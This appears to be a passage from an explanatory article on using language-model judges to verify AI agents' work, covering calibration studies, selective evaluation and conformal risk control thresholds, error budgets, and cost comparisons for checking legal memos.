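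Larger panels soon become expensive for what they add. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 coding trajectories on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning cost $0.19 per trajectory, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the reference ratings. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $0.42 and reached 0.90. Averaging the ratings of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.89 and reached 0.92. This gain may be overstated, since Apollo picked the best panel using the same data on which it reported the score. The reference ratings also came from a group of models.

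Apollo's recommended low-cost option is to average the ratings of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, which costs $0.044 per trajectory. It found that two cheap models often beat one run of an expensive one. These models were rating severity, which is a different task from giving a pass/fail verdict, so the results are weak evidence of false-pass rates.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The arrangements so far leave a team to guess how confident a judge must be before its verdict can stand. Statistical methods can set that threshold from labelled examples and guarantee a limit on the errors. One of them is selective evaluation, in which the judge's verdict counts only if its confidence is above the threshold. Jung and colleagues choose the threshold as follows:

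1. Collect examples with human labels (500 in their main test) and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count the judge's mistakes among the verdicts above it.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate, which allows for luck in the sample.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the limit exceeds the target.

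Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10%. At one threshold the judge keeps 200 verdicts and gets 10 wrong. The observed error rate is 5% and the upper limit, at 90% confidence, is about 7.6%, so the threshold can go lower. At the next threshold the judge keeps 300 verdicts and gets 27 wrong. The observed rate is 9%, but the upper limit is about 11.5%, so the procedure stops and uses the previous threshold.

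The same method can set a threshold for each judge in a cascade, where a cheap model goes first and passes on the cases it is unsure about. Jung and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which had to choose the better of two summaries and agree with people at least 90% of the time. The cascade reached that target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the 90% success rate the method guarantees. GPT-4 Turbo never reached the target when it had to judge every pair. When the researchers set its threshold from the observed error rate without allowing for luck, it reached the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

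To meet the guarantee, the cascade settled only 55.7% of the pairs and left the rest for people. The two cheaper models decided more than half of the settled pairs. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the target was 80%. The cascade settled 79.1% of the pairs, and the cheaper models decided 88.1% of those.

Rubric criteria need a target other than overall agreement. If only 10% of criteria fail, a judge that passes everything would meet a guarantee of 90% agreement. A team worried about false passes should run the procedure only on the judge's passes and limit the share that is wrong. In the example above that share is 1.2%, so a useful limit would have to be lower.

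### Conformal risk control

Selective evaluation limits the errors among the verdicts that count. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced a more general method that limits the average of almost any measure of loss. The user defines a loss for each example, with a known maximum B, and a setting that makes the system stricter. Given n labelled examples, the method picks the least strict setting for which

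(n / (n + 1)) × average loss on the examples + B / (n + 1) ≤ target

The second term treats the next, unseen example as if it had the worst possible loss.

For a verifier, the loss could be 1 when it accepts a flawed memo and 0 otherwise. If k of the n labelled memos are flawed but accepted, the condition becomes (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target. With 500 labelled memos and a target of 2%, k can be at most 9, so the team would use the least strict threshold at which the verifier accepts no more than nine flawed memos. The target limits accepted flawed memos as a share of all memos, including rejected ones. If the verifier accepts few memos, the share of accepted memos that are flawed can be much higher.

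The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of labelled examples a team might have drawn, so a particular team's error may still exceed the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on finding gut polyps in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%. Selective evaluation gives a stronger guarantee, because the user chooses how likely each calibration is to meet the target.

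Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss on any example. A single judge with one threshold meets this condition, because raising the threshold can only turn accepted memos into rejected ones. A cascade may violate it, because requiring more confidence from DeepSeek before its verdict counts sends more memos to Opus, which may accept a flawed memo that DeepSeek would have rejected.

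Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. They fix this by replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with adjusting the average loss instead of each example's. That method is less cautious, but its guarantee holds only as the number of examples becomes very large. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) applies risk control to cascades with several stages.

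Much of the recent work on judges still concerns choosing between two answers. *SCOPE* (2026) keeps the error rate among a judge's accepted choices below a set level. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) does the same with several judges, which leave a pair undecided or pass it to a person when confidence is low. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) is closer to rubric checking because its judge decides whether an answer is factually correct.

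### When the guarantee no longer applies

Both methods assume that the labelled examples and the later work come from the same distribution. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes judge errors that depend on the agent's version, even though the judge stays the same. A team that upgrades its agent therefore needs new labels before it can rely on the old threshold.

Changing a judge has the same effect. During that study, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 software cases, and the researchers used the three remaining judges for their main analysis. A company whose panel lost a judge this way would have a different verifier, and it would have no guarantee until it set the threshold again.

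Retrying and training also change the mix of outputs that the verifier checks. A team can handle retries by treating the whole loop as one system and labeling its final outputs. Training keeps changing the agent, so a threshold set at the start offers little protection later.

Errors also tend to cluster within a memo, so an upper limit that treats each criterion as an independent example will be too optimistic. Counting whole memos, as in the 2% example, is safer but requires more labelled documents. If the labels come from Opus, the guarantee limits only disagreement with Opus.

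## How much verification does a risk budget require?

A statistical guarantee keeps errors below a target, but someone has to choose the target. A risk budget is a limit, set in advance, on how many wrong results a team will accept over a stated amount of work, or on how much loss they may cause. A law firm might allow at most 100 missed failures per 1,000 memos, for example. That limit determines the highest false-pass rate its verifier can have:

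highest false-pass rate = allowed false passes / (number of criteria × failure base rate)

If each memo has 59 criteria, 1,000 memos have 59,000. If 10% of those criteria fail, there are 5,900 failures, and the firm needs a false-pass rate of 1.7% or less to let no more than about 100 through. DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 10.7%, would let about 630 through.

### Error budgets and tolerable risk

Engineers who run large websites have worked with such limits for years. In an example from Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service must answer 99.99% of its 2.5 million daily requests, so it may fail 250 of them. Developers and reliability engineers agree on an error budget for each quarter. Developers can release new features until they use up the budget, and then releases stop until the service is more reliable. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* justifies this on the grounds that 100% reliability is the wrong target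 for nearly everything except products like pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, sets an agent's risk budget by multiplying the tolerated error rate by the number of decisions. The agent gets more freedom while plenty of the budget remains and more human review as it runs down.

A verifier's budget is harder to track than a website's. Google's monitoring system counts failed requests, but a false pass looks like a success until someone finds the mistake. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 publicly documented failures of deployed AI systems and found that existing monitoring gave no sign of 53% of them. A firm therefore has to audit work that passed to know how much of its budget it has used.

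Safety regulators also set a limit on risk that cost cannot override. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, divides risk into three regions, which date from a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Some risks are unacceptable, some are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if the company has made them as low as is reasonably practicable. According to Risktec, a safety consultancy, hazardous industries generally set the upper limit of tolerable risk at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and treat 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Industries other than nuclear power may need different limits, according to the 1992 document, which is published by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR.

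For the middle region, HSE cites a court case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court held that the owner must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. A firm can treat verification the same way, by setting a fixed limit on the worst errors and comparing costs for the rest.

### The price of avoiding a false pass

The comparison needs three costs:

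total expected cost = verification + (false passes × loss per false pass) + (false fails × cost of review)

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a similar calculation for coding agents, which starts with the value of the work and subtracts computing costs, human attention and expected losses from failures.

The next table applies the legal study's error rates and the reconstructed costs to 1,000 criteria, of which 100 really fail. Claude Opus 4.7 has no errors in the table only because its verdicts are the reference for counting errors.

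| Verifier | Cost | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, whole rubric per call | $0.10 | 15.6 | 44 |
| DeepSeek, one criterion per call | $5.30 | 10.7 | 30 |
| Opus, one criterion per call | $96 | 0 | 0 |

Switching from batched to separate DeepSeek calls costs $5.20 and avoids 4.9 false passes, or about $1 each. Switching from there to Opus costs another $91 and avoids the remaining 10.7, or about $8.50 each. Leaving false fails aside, each step is worth taking if a false pass would cost the firm more than the step costs per false pass avoided.

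The firm should compare the steps one at a time. If each false pass loses the firm $7, separate DeepSeek calls cost $80 in total, including losses, compared with $96 for Opus. Comparing only batched DeepSeek with Opus would miss this, because that step costs about $6 per false pass avoided and so looks worthwhile. Google reasons about reliability in the same way. For a service that earns $1 million, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth at most $900.

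False fails can change how much verification is worth buying. The average American lawyer billed $313 an hour in 2024 (Maxwell, 2025, in *Harvey*), so a five-minute review costs about $26. If a lawyer reviews every failed criterion, switching from batched to separate DeepSeek calls saves about $360 in unnecessary reviews, and switching to Opus saves another $780. Both switches then pay for themselves even if a missed failure costs nothing. If Opus rechecks the fails for 9.6 cents each, false fails hardly matter.

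These prices assume that Opus's verdicts are correct and that calls aren't cached. If Opus was too strict in half of the cases counted as DeepSeek's false passes, moving to Opus avoids only half as many real false passes, and the price per false pass avoided doubles to about $17. If caching lowers the price of Opus to roughly $13 per 1,000 criteria, going straight from batched DeepSeek to Opus costs 83 cents per false pass avoided. Separate DeepSeek calls would then be a poor choice, unless caching made them cheaper too.

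*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measured these trade-offs on the simulated shop in tau2-bench. After each conversation, the agent's own model read up to the last eight messages and decided whether to accept the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. On tasks that changed customers' records, this check reduced false passes by 48 per 100 conversations and cost less than a cent per conversation, or 1.6 cents per false pass avoided.

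A fuller system, which added a written plan, memory and a repair step to the check, reduced false passes by 50 per 100 conversations at twelve times the added cost of the check alone. Each additional false pass avoided cost about $6, though the difference between the two systems is small enough to be chance. When Zhang and colleagues assumed a loss of $2 per false pass, giving the agent a written plan was worth more than either system. When they assumed a loss of $200, the fuller system was worth slightly more than the check alone.

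Their calculation leaves out the cost of rejecting correct work, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose accepting a wrong result costs $2 and a correct result is worth $20. Catching the 83 wrong results would save $166, but the check also rejected 16 correct ones, which would cost $320 if nobody recovered them.

### Rare failures cost more to catch

The verifier has to check every criterion, including those that pass, so avoiding each false pass costs more when failures are rare. If the false-pass rates stay the same, halving the share of criteria that fail doubles the cost of avoiding each false pass.

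| Base rate | From batched to separate DeepSeek calls | From separate DeepSeek calls to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10.60 | $85 |
| 4% | $2.65 | $21 |
| 10% | $1.06 | $8.50 |
| 14% | $0.76 | $6.10 |
| 30% | $0.35 | $2.80 |

The 14% row may be closest to the legal study. ZenML's *Hybrid Agent Architecture with Open-Source Workers and Frontier Advisors for Legal AI* reports a mean LAB score of 0.863 for Kimi K2.6, the model that wrote the study's memos. If that score is the share of criteria met, the model fails about 14% of them, though the tasks and agent software may have differed from the study's. The strongest agents on the LAB leaderboards fail about 4% to 10%.

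A better agent also produces fewer failures for the verifier to miss. If 4% of criteria fail, separate DeepSeek calls let through about four failures per 1,000 criteria instead of eleven, so the firm may be able to stay within its risk budget without a better verifier. But this holds only if the remaining failures are as easy to spot, and a stronger agent's mistakes are often harder to spot.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, also finds that language models are worth their cost only where bad citations are common or where people review the flags and discard the false alarms. Otherwise, simple rules are enough, at about a hundredth of the price.

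### Why an average is not enough

Two verifiers that miss the same number of failures can cause very different losses. Google compares an address book that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Engineers would fix the first fault while the service kept running, but might shut it down for the second. In a legal memo, a wrong font and a missed restriction on the Pinnacle licence each count as one false pass.

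Errors also come in groups. Suppose the firm expects 100 missed failures per quarter. If they are independent, the actual number will fall between about 80 and 120 in 95% of quarters. If they come in groups of ten, perhaps because the verifier misreads a clause that many contracts share, the range widens to about 40 to 160. To stay below 100 in 39 of 40 quarters, the firm needs an average of about 82 missed failures if they are independent, or 54 if they come in groups of ten.

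A safety margin won't help if the verifier cannot detect a whole type of failure. For example, LAB's grading program once dropped tracked changes. If 2% of the firm's 5,900 failures were visible only in tracked changes, a verifier with this fault would miss all 118, which alone would exceed the budget of 100. A test with 100 failures would include only about two of this type, so the firm could easily mistake the problem for ordinary error.

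### Dividing the budget by severity

The firm can set a separate limit for each level of severity. The lawyers who write the rubric should assign the levels, because they know what each mistake would cost the client. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a model to find errors in an agent's work and rate them from 0 to 10, but any errors the model misses go unrated.

Here is an invented budget for 1,000 memos with 59 criteria each, again with a 10% base rate.

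| Severity | Criteria per memo | Failures in 1,000 memos | Loss per missed failure | Allowed misses | Highest false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 300 | $10,000 | 5 | 1.7% |
| Major | 16 | 1,600 | $200 | 100 | 6.3% |
| Minor | 40 | 4,000 | $5 | 1,000 | 25% |

In total, the firm allows 1,105 misses, or 19% of all failures. At its measured false-pass rate of 15.6%, batched DeepSeek would stay within that total, with about 920 misses. But around 47 of them would be critical, more than nine times the limit. *CENTRY* (2026), which divides an AI system's risk budget among its data, hardware and models, also warns that one part can exceed its limit while unused room in another keeps the total acceptable.

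Separate limits let the firm choose the cheapest verifier that is accurate enough for each level. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a method that automates a similar choice. It learns which verifier to use for each answer while keeping false accepts and false rejects below set limits.

### Proving a false-pass rate

Before relying on a verifier, the firm needs evidence that the verifier's false-pass rate is low enough. Suppose the verifier catches all n real failures in a test. If its false-pass rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so the firm can be 95% confident that the false-pass rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

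To show a miss rate of 1% or less, the verifier must catch every one of about 300 real failures. If 10% of criteria fail, finding that many takes about 3,000 labelled criteria. Labelling them would cost about $30,000 at RuVerBench's rate of roughly $10 per label, while running batched DeepSeek on the same criteria would cost 30 cents.

| False-pass rate to prove | Failures needed, with no misses | Labelled criteria | Labelling cost |
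|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 60 | 600 | $6,000 |
| 1% or less | 300 | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.1% or less | 3,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |

At a 4% base rate, finding the 300 failures needed for the 1% test takes 7,500 labels and costs $75,000. The test needs about 470 failures if the verifier misses one and about 630 if it misses two. A verifier with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 300, so a verifier's miss rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably.

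The rule of three assumes that the failures are independent. If they come in groups of four that the verifier either catches or misses together, 300 failures provide as much evidence as 75 independent ones, so the firm can show only that the rate is 4% or less.

Checking a sample of live work takes longer to give the same assurance than checking all of it. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested this on mathematics answers with an error limit of 40%. Certifying the system took about 70 answers when the researchers checked every one, and about 705 when they checked a tenth of them.

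### Finding more failures to test on

The test is cheaper when more of the work fails. In the research reports that Peng and colleagues labelled for RuVerBench, 984 of 1,615 criteria fail. At that rate, collecting 300 failures would take about 490 labels and cost $4,900. A law firm could get a similar mix by including memos from a weaker agent or by planting errors in good memos. But these failures may be easier to catch than those of the firm's own agent.

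The firm could also have several models judge the agent's real work, then ask lawyers to label every piece that at least one model marked as a failure. The verifier under test should not be the only model choosing examples, because the test would then contain only failures it had already caught.

This approach doesn't make the proof much cheaper, because the lawyers must also look for failures that every model missed. Suppose the models flag 1,200 of 10,000 criteria, and 900 of those really fail. The lawyers label 500 of the other 8,800 and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the 8,800 could still fail, or about 53. The verifier would have passed all 53, so its false-pass rate could be as high as 5.5% even if it caught the other 900 failures. To get that upper limit down to 1%, the lawyers would have to label about 2,900 of the unflagged criteria, nearly as many as in the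 original test.

A test set with extra failures is still a cheap way to reject a bad verifier. If a verifier misses half of 60 planted errors, the firm can reject it without further testing. To estimate the base rate and the false-fail rate, the firm should either use only representative work or correct for the extra failures.

### Retesting after a change

A test result, like a statistical guarantee, no longer holds once the verifier, prompt or agent changes. Bajaj lists unannounced provider updates as a cause of failures. DeepSeek released a retrained model under the V4 Flash name on 31 July 2026, then switched the model behind that name to V4.1 Flash in September. A firm that has used the name since the June study has therefore had three different verifiers.

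The firm can test changes to the verifier or its prompt cheaply, because the lawyers' labels describe the memos and so remain valid. Rerunning the 3,000 labelled criteria costs 30 cents with batched DeepSeek calls and about $290 with separate Opus calls. The firm should use some labels only for final tests, not to improve the prompt. It should also rerun the test on a schedule, in case the provider changes the model without notice.

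A new agent is much more expensive to test because it writes different memos, which need new labels. If the firm upgraded its agent every month and repeated the full test each time, labelling would cost $360,000 a year. By comparison, having Opus judge 1,000 memos per quarter with separate calls would cost about $23,000 a year. A smaller test with 60 failures costs $6,000 and can reveal a large increase in false passes. Until the new agent passes, the firm can limit it to a small share of memos and have lawyers check more of those memos.

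### Three designs for 1,000 memos

Suppose the firm produces 1,000 memos per quarter and adopts the budget in the severity table. Lawyers review the critical and major criteria that the verifier marks as failed, at $26 each. The agent corrects the minor ones at negligible cost, since a missed minor failure costs only $5 and would hardly be worth a lawyer's review. The memo then goes to the client with any failures the verifier missed.

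Assume that, by the lawyers' standard, batched DeepSeek wrongly passes 20% of real failures and wrongly fails 7% of good criteria. Opus, with one criterion per call, wrongly passes 5% and wrongly fails 2%. These invented rates allow for mistakes by Opus, which the legal study could not measure. The firm considers three designs:

- **DeepSeek:** one call per memo for the whole rubric.
- **Opus:** a separate call for every criterion.
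- **Mixed:** batched DeepSeek for minor criteria and separate Opus calls for the rest. Lawyers also check every critical criterion that Opus passes.

The table assumes that the lawyers make no mistakes and leaves out the cost of fixing real failures.

| | DeepSeek | Opus | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical misses (limit 5) | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Major misses (limit 100) | 320 | 80 | 80 |
| Minor misses (limit 1,000) | 800 | 200 | 800 |
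| Model costs | $6 | $5,700 | $1,800 |
| Lawyers' checks of critical passes | $0 | $0 | $69,200 |
| Reviews of false fails | $31,100 | $8,900 | $8,900 |
| Expected loss from misses | $668,000 | $167,000 | $20,000 |
| Total expected cost | $699,000 | $182,000 | $100,000 |

Only the mixed design meets all three limits, and it has the lowest total cost. Most of its verification spending goes to lawyers' time, which costs about $4,600 for each critical miss avoided. If a critical miss cost the firm only $2,000, using Opus alone would be cheaper overall but would still exceed the limit of five. The firm would then have to pay for the lawyers anyway or decide that its limit was too strict.

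Using DeepSeek for the minor criteria saves little here. It lowers model costs by about $3,800 but adds $3,000 in expected losses. With caching, Opus could judge the minor criteria for about $500, so the firm would do better to use Opus for everything and keep the lawyers' checks.

From those checks, the firm also gets labels for all 3,000 critical criteria, including about 300 failures. If Opus caught every failure, the firm could be 95% confident that Opus's false-pass rate on critical criteria was 1% or less. The lawyers could then check only a sample of the critical passes, as long as the agent and the verifier stayed the same. If Opus missed about 15 failures, as assumed here, the lawyers would have to keep checking every critical pass.
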